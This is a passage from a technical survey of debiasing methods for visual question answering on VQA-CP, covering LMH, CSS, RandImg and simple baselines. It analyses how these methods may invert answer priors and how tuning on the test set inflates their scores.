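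When the image is uninformative, a $g$ slightly above 1 is enough to make the main model always choose the answer that was less common in training. At $g = 1.1$, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.45 and so always answers "no". It would be right on 90% of the reversed test and on 10% of data distributed like the training set.

### The weights that Clark and colleagues report

The paper shows $g$ for eight training questions from VQA-CP, two for each of four question types. In each pair, only one question has the answer that the bias-only model ranks highest.

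| Question | Correct answer | Bias-only model's top answer | $g$, Learned-Mixin | $g$, LMH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a black bear? | no | no | 4.65 | 5.96 |
| Is this a photo or painting? | painting | no | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| How many animals? | 2 | 2 | 5.61 | 5.89 |
| How many birds? | 17 | 2 | 0.17 | 1.95 |
| What color is the door? | white | white | 0.87 | 4.32 |
| What color is the tennis court? | purple | white | 0.11 | 2.34 |
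| What kind of food is in the box? | pizza | pizza | 0.06 | 2.93 |
| What kind of birds are in the picture? | seagull | pizza | 0.00 | 1.89 |

Within each type, $g$ is larger where the bias-only model is right. Clark and colleagues found the same tendency on the test data, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between $g$ and the bias-only model's expected accuracy. "Is this a photo or painting?" rightly gets a low weight because its type makes "yes" and "no" likely, although neither answers the question.

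The penalty raised $g$ in all eight cases. With LMH, $g$ is above 1 in seven of the eight cases and above 2 in five. Even without the penalty, Learned-Mixin has a $g$ of 4.65 on a yes/no question and 5.61 on a counting question. If the yes/no example applied directly, such weights would mean strong inversion.

It applies only roughly, for two reasons. First, LMH softens the bias-only model's probabilities by adding a learned amount to them, which weakens the bias, so a larger $g$ is needed for the same effect. For example, adding 0.1 to both 0.9 and 0.1 reduces the odds from 9 to 5, and the main model then reaches even odds at $g = 1.37$. Second, a large $g$ can be a legitimate correction when the bias-only model is less confident than it should be. Clark and colleagues explain the high values on Adversarial SQuAD this way, and a model that receives only the words "is this a" may well be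 underconfident about a particular question. The weights are therefore compatible with inversion but don't prove it.

### Results on VQA-CP v2 and VQA v2

With UpDn as the main model, Clark and colleagues report accuracies on VQA-CP v2 of 39.18% without debiasing, 40.06% with reweighting, 39.93% with the product, 48.69% with Learned-Mixin and 52.05% with LMH. The best earlier result in their comparison, from Grand and Belinkov's adversarial method, was almost ten points below LMH.

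Their code repository, *bottom up attention vqa*, adds to the paper's results a breakdown by answer type and scores for copies of the models trained and tested on VQA v2. All numbers are averages over eight runs. The VQA-CP scores come from a repeat of the experiments and differ slightly from those in the paper. Each cell gives percentage accuracy on the VQA-CP v2 test set, then on the VQA v2 validation set.

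| Method | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 39.34 / 63.38 | 42.13 / 81.17 | 12.29 / 42.50 | 45.29 / 55.37 |
| Reweighting | 39.92 / 62.41 | 44.31 / 79.51 | 12.52 / 41.84 | 45.13 / 54.86 |
| Bias Product | 40.04 / 63.21 | 43.40 / 81.02 | 12.32 / 42.30 | 45.89 / 55.20 |
| Learned-Mixin | 48.78 / 63.26 | 72.78 / 81.16 | 14.61 / 42.22 | 45.58 / 55.22 |
| LMH | 52.01 / 56.35 | 72.58 / 65.06 | 31.12 / 37.63 | 46.97 / 54.69 |

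The product achieves almost nothing here, although it did well on two of the three synthetic tests. The softening may be part of the reason. The added amount can be anything up to 1, and near that limit it shrinks odds of 9 to about 1.7. In the yes/no example, the main model would then still give "yes" a probability of 0.84. Learned-Mixin can make up for softening by raising $g$, which the product cannot do.

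About 8.9 of the 9.4 points that Learned-Mixin gains come from yes/no questions. The entropy penalty adds 3.2 points, about 2.5 of them from number questions, where accuracy more than doubles. On "other" questions, LMH scores only 1.7 points higher than plain UpDn, but RUBi scored lower than UpDn.

LMH lowers accuracy on VQA v2 by seven points, while Learned-Mixin barely lowers it. With LMH, yes/no accuracy falls by 16 points to 65.06%. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* reached 65.55% on the same questions by drawing answers at random according to their training frequency for each question type. *Counterfactual VQA* took the drop as a sign that the entropy penalty makes the model over-correct.

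The formulas suggest why the penalty does so much damage on a balanced dataset. If "yes" has a prior of only 0.6, the entropy at $g = 1$ is 0.67, just below its maximum of 0.69, so the penalty pushes $g$ higher. At $g = 5$ the entropy is down to 0.36, but the main model then gives "yes" a probability of 0.16 without visual evidence, so correcting a slight bias towards "yes" that hardly needed it has produced a strong bias towards "no".

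Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering*, tested for inversion by feeding only the visual features to UpDn's answer classifier, which should leave no link between question and answer for a debiasing method to remove. On VQA-CP, LMH still raised this reduced model's accuracy from 33.18% to 43.68%, above the full UpDn's 39.89%. On VQA v2, it lowered accuracy from 45.67% to 27.18%. Han and colleagues concluded that LMH gains mainly by penalising the answers that are most common in training. The reduced model probably still received some information about the question, perhaps through UpDn's attention weights, since 45.67% is about what question-only models score on VQA v2. Even so, the opposite effects on the two datasets are what one would expect from inversion.

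### Caveats about tuning and useful patterns

Clark and colleagues had no suitable validation data, so they chose the penalty weight $\lambda$ by accuracy on the test set, which they call an important caveat. This was common in work on VQA-CP. The choice matters a good deal for LMH because $\lambda$ has no obvious default. It was 0.36 for VQA-CP and ranged from 0.005 to 2.0 across their experiments. Learned-Mixin has no penalty weight, and Clark and colleagues did not tune the main model's other settings or stop training early. Learned-Mixin's gain from 39.18% to 48.69% therefore does not depend on test-set tuning, unlike LMH's further rise to 52.05%.

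Clark and colleagues note that better results on the shifted test sets usually come with somewhat lower accuracy on data like the training set. As with RUBi, the main model learns little from examples that the bias-only model already gets right. Clark and colleagues would prefer a method that made the model solve those examples without relying on the bias.

LMH can also weaken useful patterns. *MUTANT* (2020), which trains on altered images and questions, described LMH as the most effective debiasing method developed for VQA-CP, but adding LMH to *MUTANT*'s training lowered accuracy. The paper suggests that LMH suppressed helpful regularities that the altered examples had introduced.

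### Results outside visual question answering

LMH also improved results on three text benchmarks, each with its own bias-only model. HANS tests whether models wrongly treat shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from another, using pairs in which the second sentence contains only words from the first. With a bias-only model built on word overlap, LMH raised the accuracy of BERT, a pretrained language model, from 62.40 to 66.15%, but simple reweighting reached 69.19%. On Adversarial SQuAD, the bias-only model picked sentences that share words with the question. LMH gained about nine points there but lost almost five on ordinary SQuAD. Because the misleading sentences never repeat pronouns or numbers from the question, this bias-only model ignored both. Without that adjustment, the gain was about six points. For TriviaQA-CP, Clark and colleagues removed all questions about places,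 or all questions about people, from the training data and tested on them. LMH raised the share of exactly correct answers from 41.23 to 47.77% for places and from 39.69 to 44.37% for people, and lost less than two points on ordinary test data.

These results are good evidence that the method can counter a bias of known form in tasks that have little in common with VQA. It also works with other main models, because it needs only their output and last hidden layer. *Compressing And Debiasing Vision-Language Pre-Trained Models for Visual Question Answering* (2022), for example, applied it to LXMERT, a pretrained transformer for images and text. The method still requires the bias to be specified in advance. A follow-up by Clark and colleagues, *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020), tried to remove this requirement by having a smaller model find the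 bias during training.

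## CSS: training on images and questions with the decisive part removed

RUBi and LMH change how much a model learns from each training example, but they don't change the examples themselves. *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) introduces CSS, which adds new examples. CSS removes the part of an image or question that the answer depends on, and trains the model to stop giving the original answer. A model that answers "green" whenever a question begins with "what color" gets these altered examples wrong.

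CSS resembles the paired images of VQA v2, for which crowd workers found a second photograph that gave the same question a different answer. CSS doesn't need crowd workers, but because it doesn't supply a new correct answer, it can only train the model not to give the original one. It is added to another method, and the best results came from combining it with LMH.

### Removing an object from the image

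Chen and colleagues use the question "What color is the man's tie?" with the answer "green" as their example. The model first trains on this example in the ordinary way. CSS then alters either the image or the question, with equal probability.

1. Select candidate objects. UpDn's object detector names the object in each region. CSS extracts the nouns from the question and answer, such as "man" and "tie", and keeps the regions whose names are most similar to them. It measures similarity with GloVe vectors, which lie close together for words that occur in similar contexts.
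2. Score each candidate. If $P(a)$ is the model's probability for the correct answer and $v_i$ the vector that describes region $i$, the score is
$$s(a, v_i) = (\nabla_{v_i} P(a))^\top \mathbf{1}.$$
This is the sum of the derivatives of $P(a)$ with respect to all the numbers in $v_i$. The score is high if a small increase in those numbers would make "green" more probable.
3. Choose the critical objects. CSS goes down the ranking and stops as soon as the chosen set $I^+$ holds more than 0.65 of the total weight of the candidate set $\mathcal{I}$:
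$$\frac{\sum_{i \in I^+} e^{s(a, v_i)}}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{I}} e^{s(a, v_j)}} > 0.65$$
4. Remove them. The altered image $I^-$ consists of all regions of the original except the critical ones.

If the candidates "tie", "shirt" and "man" score 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and CSS removes only the tie. With scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, the tie's share is 0.51, and CSS removes the shirt as well. If a model ignores the image, all the scores are close to zero, and CSS removes about two thirds of the candidates, whatever they show. Removal can also be incomplete because regions overlap. The region around the man's chest may still show the tie after CSS removes the "tie" region.

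### The label "not green"

CSS labels the altered image using the model's own predictions instead of human annotators. It gives the model only the critical regions and the original question, then removes the model's $N$ highest-ranked answers from the list of correct ones. If "green" is among those $N$ answers, the critical regions were enough to produce it, and the rest of the image should no longer support it. Otherwise, "green" stays as the label, even though the tie may be missing from the altered image.

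If "green" was the only correct answer, deleting it leaves the altered example with a target of 0 for every candidate answer, including "red" and "blue". UpDn can train on such a target because it scores each answer separately. If the model gives "green" a score of 0.8, that answer adds 0.22 to the loss on the original example and 1.61 on the altered one.

All-zero labels are probably very common, because most training questions have only a few correct answers and the label is all zeros whenever those answers are all among the model's top $N$. For yes/no questions, a trained model will usually rank "yes" and "no" first and second whichever regions it receives, so if $N$ is 2 or more, the label hardly depends on whether CSS found the right objects.

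### Removing a word from the question

CSS scores the words of a question in the same way as image regions. It sets aside the words of the question type, here "what color", and replaces the highest-scoring remaining word, "tie", with a mask token. The altered question reads "What color is the man's [MASK]?" To set its label, CSS keeps the question type and "tie", masks every other word, and checks whether the model still ranks "green" highly for the full image. If it does, CSS again removes "green" from the label.

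Masking one word worked better than masking several, and the training command in the released code, *CSS VQA* (2020), masks one. Chen and colleagues compared this and other settings by accuracy on the VQA-CP v2 test set, so the caveat about LMH's penalty weight applies here too.

Because the question type stays in place, training repeatedly pairs "what color" with a target of zero for the usual colours, which should weaken the link between the phrase and those colours. But a model could also learn to give no answer when it sees the mask token, which would be of little use on real questions because they never contain the token.

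### How much the gain depends on the host

Chen and colleagues added CSS to four base models, including Bias Product, the plain product-of-experts model from which LMH developed. The table gives their accuracy on VQA-CP v2 as percentages.

| Host | Without CSS | Altered questions only | Altered images only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.68 | 40.05 | 40.98 | 41.16 |
| Bias Product | 39.86 | 40.73 | 49.65 | 48.32 |
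| RUBi | 45.23 | 46.31 | 46.00 | 46.67 |
| LMH | 52.45 | 56.66 | 58.23 | 58.95 |

CSS adds about 1.5 points each to plain UpDn and RUBi, and 6.5 to LMH. LMH's accuracy rises from 69.81 to 84.37% on yes/no questions, from 44.46 to 49.42% on number questions, and from 45.54 to 48.21% on "other" questions. Yes/no questions account for roughly 4.2 of the 6.5 points. On VQA-CP v1, CSS raises LMH's overall accuracy from 55.27 to 60.95%, but accuracy on "other" questions falls by a point.

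If the altered examples mainly taught a model to look at ties, plain UpDn should benefit at least as much as LMH, since it has more to learn. The all-zero labels may be the explanation instead. Suppose again that 90% of the training answers to a question type are "yes" and that the images are uninformative. Suppose also that every example has a copy with an all-zero label, and that the model can't tell the copies from the originals. The average target is then 0.45 for "yes" and 0.05 for "no", and plain UpDn learns exactly these scores. In a product ensemble, the bias-only model's odds are 9 for "yes" and 1/9 for "no", and the main model's odds are the target odds divided by these.

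| | Scores for "yes" and "no", originals only | With all-zero copies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain UpDn | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.45 and 0.05 |
| Main model from a product ensemble | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.08 and 0.32 |

For plain UpDn, the copies halve both scores, and the answer is still "yes". For the ensemble's main model, they turn a tie into a preference for "no", which was rare in training. So all-zero labels can produce prior inversion even without LMH's entropy penalty. This preference raises accuracy wherever the split reversed the usual answer, as it did for the "Is there a" questions that Agrawal and colleagues examined.

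The calculation is a simplification, but it fits the results for Bias Product. Altered images raised its yes/no accuracy from 41.96% to 74.98%, while altered questions raised it by only a point. A missing image region is presumably harder for the model to detect than a mask token, so altered images better fit the assumption that copies and originals look alike.

Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, trained LMH on CSS's additional examples but left the images and questions unaltered, so that only the labels changed. Accuracy on VQA-CP v2 was 57.54%, 0.3 points below CSS, so removing objects and words contributed almost nothing to the benchmark score. Gat et al. attribute the result to a shift in the training priors towards those of the test set. A much simpler baseline, pairing questions with random images, also does well on this benchmark.

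### The small gap between VQA-CP v2 and VQA v2

On VQA v2, Chen and colleagues report 59.91% accuracy for LMH with CSS and 61.64% for LMH alone. The gap between each model's VQA v2 and VQA-CP v2 scores is 23.74 points for UpDn, 9.19 for LMH and 0.96 for LMH with CSS. They take the small gap with CSS as evidence that it further reduces language bias.

The gap between VQA v2 and VQA-CP v2 scores also shrinks when the VQA v2 score falls. In the same comparison, RUBi's gap of 5.33 points is smaller than LMH's, although RUBi does worse on both datasets. Its VQA v2 score there is 50.56%, about 12 points below what Le and colleagues later measured. LMH's gap is also uncertain, since Clark and colleagues' own code gives a lower VQA v2 score, which would put the gap at about four points. When Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) reran CSS in *Learning to Contrast the Counterfactual Samples for Robust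 Visual Question Answering*, it scored lower on VQA v2 (55.50%) than on VQA-CP v2 (57.74%).

The average also hides large differences between answer types, even in the original results for LMH with CSS:

| Answer type | VQA-CP v2 | VQA v2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 84.37 | 73.25 | −11.12 |
| Number | 49.42 | 39.77 | −9.65 |
| Other | 48.21 | 55.11 | 6.90 |

The 11-point gain on yes/no questions when the prior changes suggests that the model has inverted the prior rather than just stopped using it. The overall gap is close to zero because the gains on yes/no and number questions offset the loss on "other" questions.

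### Evidence on relevant objects and words

Chen and colleagues wanted their models to be accurate, to rely on the right image regions, and to notice changes in the wording of a question. They measured the last two with their own scores, Average Importance (AI) and Confidence Improvement (CI), and with a test on rephrased questions. All values are percentages.

| Model | AI, most influential object | CI | One rephrasing correct | Four rephrasings all correct |
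|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 22.70 | 6.01 | 49.94 | 28.08 |
| LMH | 29.67 | 7.44 | 51.68 | 29.11 |
| LMH with CSS | 33.43 | 9.03 | 55.04 | 31.17 |

The AI score takes the objects with the most influence on the model's answer and averages the similarity of their names to the nouns in the question and answer. Chen and colleagues used word similarity because they had no human labels of the relevant objects, but an object can matter even if its name isn't close to the question's wording. CSS also uses this similarity to select candidates for removal, so the score partly measures what CSS trains the model to do. Even so, altered images alone raised the score only from 29.67 to 30.24, and most of the increase came after adding altered questions.

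The extended version of the paper, *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2021), redefined both AI and CI, and the result did not hold under the new definition of AI. The original CSS scored 16.54, below LMH's 17.81.

CI measures how much a model relies on an important noun in a test question, by how far its confidence in the correct answer falls when the noun is removed. The original formula counts the fall only for questions that the model answered correctly but divides by the number of all questions, so a more accurate model gets a higher CI even if each word matters no more than before. Dividing CI by accuracy on VQA-CP v2 roughly corrects for this and gives about 15 for UpDn, 14 for LMH and 15 for LMH with CSS.

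The rephrasing test used an existing set of reworded questions, split the same way as VQA-CP. CSS increased the share of questions answered correctly in all four wordings, but accuracy on single wordings rose in proportion. For all three models, the last column of the table is 56–57% of the one before it. So the models with CSS are right more often, but hardly more consistent for a given level of accuracy.

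Gat and colleagues measured reliance on the image more directly, by swapping the images between test questions after training and recording how much accuracy fell, relative to a normalising factor. Of the VQA-CP models they compared, CSS relied least on the image, with a score of 37.01%, and most on the question, with 86.30%. On yes/no questions its image score was only 3.6%, which means that it lost less than four points of accuracy when given the wrong image, so nearly all of its high yes/no accuracy must come from the question.

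### Contrastive training and the 2021 version

CSS trains on original and altered examples separately, and nothing in its loss compares the two. Liang and colleagues added such a comparison. For each example they took three vectors from the layer in which the model combines image and question: $o$ for the original input, $p$ for the version with only the critical part, and $n$ for the version without it. With $c$ as the cosine similarity of two vectors, the extra loss is

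$$L_c = -\log \frac{e^{c(o,p)}}{e^{c(o,p)} + e^{c(o,n)}}.$$

The contrastive loss is 0.69 when the original is equally similar to both versions. It falls towards its minimum of 0.13 as the original becomes more similar to the version that keeps the decisive part and less similar to the one that lacks it. On VQA-CP v2, adding this loss raised the accuracy of LMH with CSS from 57.74% to 59.18%, but that of UpDn with CSS only from 39.77% to 40.49%.

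The extended version by Chen and colleagues also adds contrastive training, with two variants of the loss and a procedure that uses CSS to select the examples for comparison. It also has a rule for overlapping regions, with a 60% threshold. *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* reports 61.66% on VQA-CP v2 with LMH as the host and 56.55% with plain UpDn. The UpDn result is more surprising, because the original CSS reached only 41.16% with that model. The extended version removes most of the dependence on the host, and the small effect of Liang and colleagues' loss on UpDn suggests that a contrastive term alone would not have done so.

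## Simple baselines that match the debiasing methods on VQA-CP

Most of the accuracy that RUBi, LMH and CSS gain on VQA-CP comes from yes/no questions, and prior inversion appears to produce part of that gain. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), Teney, Kafle and colleagues tested how accurate a model can be through inversion alone. They built several baselines with no practical use, including one that ignores the image and answers at random. On yes/no and number questions, that baseline beat every published method in their comparison. They call this an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

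### The warning by Grand and Belinkov

Grand and Belinkov had noticed part of the problem a year earlier, while studying the adversarial method. They held out a random 10% of the VQA-CP training data and trained on the rest. The held-out questions have the same answer distribution as the training data, so they can be used to measure how much accuracy a method loses when the prior has not changed. On VQA-CP v1, the adversary raised test accuracy from 37.87 to 45.69% but lowered held-out accuracy from 65.79 to 46.94%. Across their runs on that dataset, models with higher test accuracy tended to have lower held-out accuracy. They found no significant correlation on VQA-CP v2.

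They also compared accuracy by question type on the VQA-CP v1 test set:

| Question type | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a (yes/no) | 16.75 | 93.41 |
| Does the (yes/no) | 24.02 | 94.34 |
| Is this (yes/no) | 76.96 | 64.85 |
| What color is the (other) | 47.71 | 21.36 |
| What kind of (other) | 51.43 | 35.51 |

The adversary helped most on questions where the ordinary model did far worse than a coin flip, presumably because the split had reversed the usual answer. The adversary lowered accuracy on "is this" questions, which the ordinary model mostly got right.

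Grand and Belinkov concluded that much of the advantage came from the extreme priors in VQA-CP's yes/no questions, and warned that these priors may encourage over-regularisation. They proposed using three or more splits with moderate but different ratios of "yes" to "no". But they took the model's overall yes/no accuracy of 77.64%, well above chance, as a sign that it had to some degree learned to answer without the prior. The random baseline undermines this reasoning, because a method that uses the direction of the prior shift can score well above 50% by chance.

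### Three criticisms of how researchers used VQA-CP

Teney, Kafle and colleagues first object that most methods exploit how the designers built the split. Anyone who knows a test question's type can guess that its answer was rare in training. A method can use this knowledge explicitly, as LMH does by giving its bias-only model the question type, or benefit from it unintentionally by penalising whatever answer the question makes likely. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* argues that many such methods would fail or need considerable rework if the bias had another source, such as the objects in the image.

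Their second objection is that researchers choose models by test accuracy, since VQA-CP has no validation set. Settings such as penalty weight or training length determine how strongly a method works against the prior. Researchers who keep the setting with the best test accuracy therefore select the degree of inversion that suits this test, even if the method was never meant to invert the prior. This defeats the purpose of an OOD test, which is to simulate a situation where the new distribution is unknown. Clark and colleagues considered tuning LMH on data with a related but different shift, which would have avoided the problem, but none of their datasets included such data.

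The third objection is that almost all papers measure in-domain accuracy by training a second copy of the model on VQA v2. "Yes" and "no" are about equally common for most question types there, so the second copy has little prior to invert and loses little accuracy. The first copy, trained on VQA-CP, may do badly on questions that resemble its own training data, and this would not show up in the VQA v2 results. To check for this, Teney, Kafle and colleagues held out 8,000 training questions, enough to measure accuracy with a standard error of about half a point.

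### Random answers from inverted frequencies

The random baseline needs no neural network.

1. Assign each question to one of the 65 question types by finding the longest matching opening phrase.
2. For each type, count how often each answer occurs in the training set.
3. Discard answers below a fixed count. This leaves "yes", "no", "1", "2", "3" and 1,100 "other" answers.
4. Replace each remaining count $n$ by $1/n$ and rescale the results so that they add up to one. Answers that never occurred with a type keep a probability of zero.
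5. For each test question, draw an answer at random from these probabilities.

Take the type "is there a". According to Grand and Belinkov, "no" is the answer to roughly 90% of such questions in the VQA-CP v1 training set. With 900 "no" and 100 "yes" answers, the inverted values are 1/900 and 1/100, which rescale to 0.1 and 0.9. The baseline therefore answers "yes" nine times out of ten. If 90% of the test answers are "yes", its expected accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The same calculation gives the other values in this table, which assumes that each question has exactly one correct answer:

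| Data | Share of "yes" | Drawing from training frequencies | Drawing from inverted frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training questions | 10% | 82% | 18% |
| Test with the prior reversed | 90% | 18% | 82% |
| Balanced dataset, after recounting there | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last row illustrates the third objection. Following the prior and inverting it give the same accuracy on balanced data, so retraining on that data can't distinguish between them.

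The real results show the same pattern. Each cell gives percentage accuracy on the VQA-CP v2 test set, then on the held-out training questions.

| Baseline | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training frequencies | 10.44 / 37.62 | 25.87 / 70.10 | 9.27 / 32.79 | 2.57 / 10.55 |
| Inverted frequencies | 31.81 / 24.35 | 83.25 / 55.36 | 49.30 / 11.12 | 0.02 / 0.00 |

When Teney, Kafle and colleagues counted the frequencies again on VQA v2, the two versions scored 65.55% and 64.11% on yes/no questions, so the difference almost disappeared.

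The held-out yes/no score of 55.36% is far above the 18% in the example. Many question types presumably have a weaker prior than "is there a", and VQA's accuracy rule often gives credit for both "yes" and "no". The inverted baseline is useless on "other" questions because it gives the most weight to the rarest of many answers. An answer that occurred 10 times with a question type gets 100 times the probability of one that occurred 1,000 times.

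### Discarding the model's first choice

Another baseline returns an ordinary UpDn model's second-highest-scoring answer at test time. On yes/no questions, this is nearly always the opposite of the model's first choice. Accuracy rises from 42.98 to 82.44% on yes/no questions and from 12.18 to 27.63% on number questions, but falls from 43.95 to 22.26% on "other" questions. Overall test accuracy increases from 38.82 to 40.61%, while held-out accuracy drops from 64.73 to 30.90%.

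This model takes the image as input, but it discards its top-ranked answer even when visual evidence helped put that answer first. Its yes/no score therefore clearly shows that a model can be accurate without using the image well. Retraining on VQA v2 exposes this weakness, since overall accuracy there falls from 59.93% to 31.84%. The third objection thus applies only to methods whose effect depends on the strength of the prior, not to every way of exploiting the split.

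The two yes/no scores add up to about 125%, again because both answers can earn credit. The sums on the held-out questions and on VQA v2 are almost the same. A coin flip between "yes" and "no" would therefore score an estimated 62% on these datasets, rather than 50%.

### The random-image regulariser

The strongest baseline, RandImg, resembles a real debiasing method. Teney, Kafle and colleagues first train UpDn in the ordinary way for 25 epochs (passes through the training data). They then continue with two versions of every training question, one with its own image and one with an image taken at random from another question in the same batch. The total loss is

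$$\sum_i L_{BCE}\big(f(q_i, v_i), a_i\big) + \lambda \sum_i \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(q_i, \tilde v_i)\big)_{k_i},$$

where $f$ gives the model's logits, $v_i$ is the right image, $\tilde v_i$ the random one, and $k_i$ the correct answer for the original pair. The first term is UpDn's usual binary cross-entropy. The second is the probability that the model gives to the original answer when it sees the wrong image, and the weight $\lambda$ determines how strongly training pushes this probability down.

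A model shouldn't answer "green" with confidence if the photograph doesn't show the tie, so penalising that confidence seems reasonable. But softmax probabilities add up to one, so lowering the probability of one answer raises that of others. The model can therefore reduce the penalty by preferring answers that are rarely correct for the question.

A small calculation makes the inversion visible. Suppose that 90% of the training answers to a question type are "yes", that "yes" and "no" are the only candidates, and that the images are uninformative. Let $p$ be the model's sigmoid score for "yes" and $s$ its softmax probability. The average penalty is $\lambda(0.9s + 0.1(1-s))$, which is lowest when the model always prefers "no". The usual loss pulls $p$ towards 0.9. Setting the derivatives of the total to zero gives a score of $1-p$ for "no" and

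$$p = 0.9 - 0.8\,\lambda\, s(1-s), \qquad s = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}.$$

Without the regulariser, the scores for "yes" and "no" are 0.90 and 0.10. At $\lambda = 5$ they are 0.32 and 0.68, and at $\lambda = 12$ they are 0.22 and 0.78. The model has learned to prefer the answer that was rare in training without learning anything from the images.

The table shows how this affects accuracy, in per cent, on each kind of test. The VQA v2 columns give results for models retrained on that dataset.

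| $\lambda$ | VQA-CP test, overall | Held-out, overall | VQA v2, overall | VQA-CP test, yes/no | Held-out, yes/no | VQA v2, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain UpDn) | 38.82 | 64.73 | 59.93 | 42.98 | 79.45 | 77.66 |
| 5 | 51.15 | 59.28 | 59.22 | 75.06 | 70.66 | 77.46 |
| 12 | 55.37 | 54.24 | 57.24 | 83.89 | 64.22 | 76.53 |

At $\lambda = 12$, the regulariser lowers accuracy by 10.5 points on held-out questions but by only 2.7 points after retraining on VQA v2. For yes/no questions alone, the drops are 15.2 and 1.1 points. The held-out yes/no accuracy is 64.22%, lower than the 70.10% obtained by drawing answers at random according to their training frequencies.

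The two settings also show the harm of choosing models on the test set. A researcher who maximises overall test accuracy will pick $\lambda = 12$, but $\lambda = 5$ gives higher held-out accuracy and higher accuracy on "other" questions (45.99% against 44.20%), which are much harder to guess. The extra inversion at $\lambda = 12$ gains enough on yes/no and number questions that the overall score hides both losses.

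In the same year, Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2020) proposed almost the same technique as a serious remedy. In *Overcoming Language Priors with Self-supervised Learning for Visual Question Answering*, they also pair each question with a random image from the batch and minimise the probability of the original answer, reasoning that a model should judge whether an image is relevant before answering. They began with a loss of $-\log(1-P)$, where $P$ is that probability, but switched to $P$ itself, the penalty used in RandImg, because training was more stable. Their method scored 57.59% on VQA-CP v2, which they presented as a large advance over the previous best of 49.50%. In *Submission 180*, their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, Teney, Kafle and colleagues describe RandImg as a demonstration with no practical use.

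### RUBi, LMH and CSS beside the baselines

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* includes RUBi and LMH in its comparison, but not CSS. The CSS row below comes from Chen and colleagues, so the comparison between CSS and the baselines is inferred from separate papers. All scores are percentages on the VQA-CP v2 test set.

| Method | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
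| RUBi, on S-MRL | 47.11 | 68.65 | 20.28 | 43.18 |
| LMH | 52.01 | 72.58 | 31.12 | 46.97 |
| LMH with CSS | 58.95 | 84.37 | 49.42 | 48.21 |
| Random answers, inverted | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 |
| UpDn, first choice discarded | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 |
| RandImg, $\lambda = 5$ | 51.15 | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 |
| RandImg, $\lambda = 12$ | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 |

RUBi and LMH score well below random answers on both yes/no and number questions. LMH with CSS scores about one point higher than random answers on yes/no questions and almost the same on number questions. CSS+, the refined version in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering*, scores 83.37% on yes/no questions and 52.57% on number questions.

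RUBi raises S-MRL's yes/no score from 42.85% to 68.65%, but a model that had lost its prior and guessed by coin flip would score an estimated 62% or so. The resampling baseline in the RUBi paper scored almost exactly that. About three quarters of RUBi's yes/no gain could therefore come from losing the prior, without any better use of the image. LMH scores 72.58%, about ten points above the coin-flip estimate.

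Since the random baseline fails only on "other" questions, one could combine it with a real model. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* points out that a simple classifier can tell the answer type of more than 99% of questions. The scores above imply that the test set contains about 29% yes/no, 15% number and 56% "other" questions. If plain UpDn answered the "other" questions and the random baseline answered the rest without using the image, overall accuracy would be about 56%, well above LMH. Replacing UpDn with the best version of RandImg trained on "other" questions alone would raise accuracy to about 58.4%, half a point below LMH with CSS.

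### Masked images and random images

CSS may also work like RandImg, although this too is an inference. Both methods pair a familiar question with an image that should no longer support the original answer, and train the model to lower that answer's score. CSS removes the relevant object, while RandImg replaces the whole image.

CSS's all-zero labels lower the scores of the wrong answers as well as the correct one, while RandImg's softmax penalty raises the scores of the wrong answers. This could explain why RandImg adds 12 to 17 points to plain UpDn, where CSS adds very little.

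Accuracy on "other" questions gives a further hint of inversion in CSS. With Bias Product as the host, where altered images helped so much on yes/no questions, Chen and colleagues measured a slight fall on "other" questions, from 46.25 to 45.50%. If the altered images had mainly taught the model to look at the right objects, accuracy on "other" questions would probably have risen too. It did rise by 2.6 points with LMH as the host, so inversion may not be the whole explanation.

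### Other explanations for the same scores

Two methods can reach the same score in different ways. A model that interpreted every image correctly would also score above 83% on yes/no questions, so the random baseline shows only that such a score is not evidence that a model uses the image.

Accuracy on held-out training questions could help separate the two explanations, but the original papers on RUBi, LMH and CSS don't report it. A large drop on these questions wouldn't be enough to show inversion, since a model that simply stopped using the prior would also lose some accuracy. Inversion becomes the more likely explanation when accuracy on held-out yes/no questions falls below that of random draws from the training answer frequencies, as it does for RandImg at $\lambda = 12$.

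This distinction also limits the first objection, because reducing a model's dependence on the question can be a legitimate improvement. In the "is there a" example, a model that always answers "no" scores 10% on the reversed test, while one that has lost the prior scores 50% before it has learned anything from the image. That gain would carry over to other shifts in the answers. Always answering "yes" would raise the score to 90%, but this further gain would not carry over. When researchers tune a method on the test set, it can move from the first kind of gain to the second.

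RandImg itself can bring a modest benefit. Teney, Kafle and colleagues trained and tested it on "other" questions alone, where inversion is of little help:

| $\lambda$ | VQA-CP test, "other" | Held-out, "other" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.96 | 59.14 |
| 2 | 47.85 | 57.52 |
| 4 | 47.95 | 56.89 |
| 6 | 47.52 | 56.27 |
| 12 | 46.20 | 53.27 |

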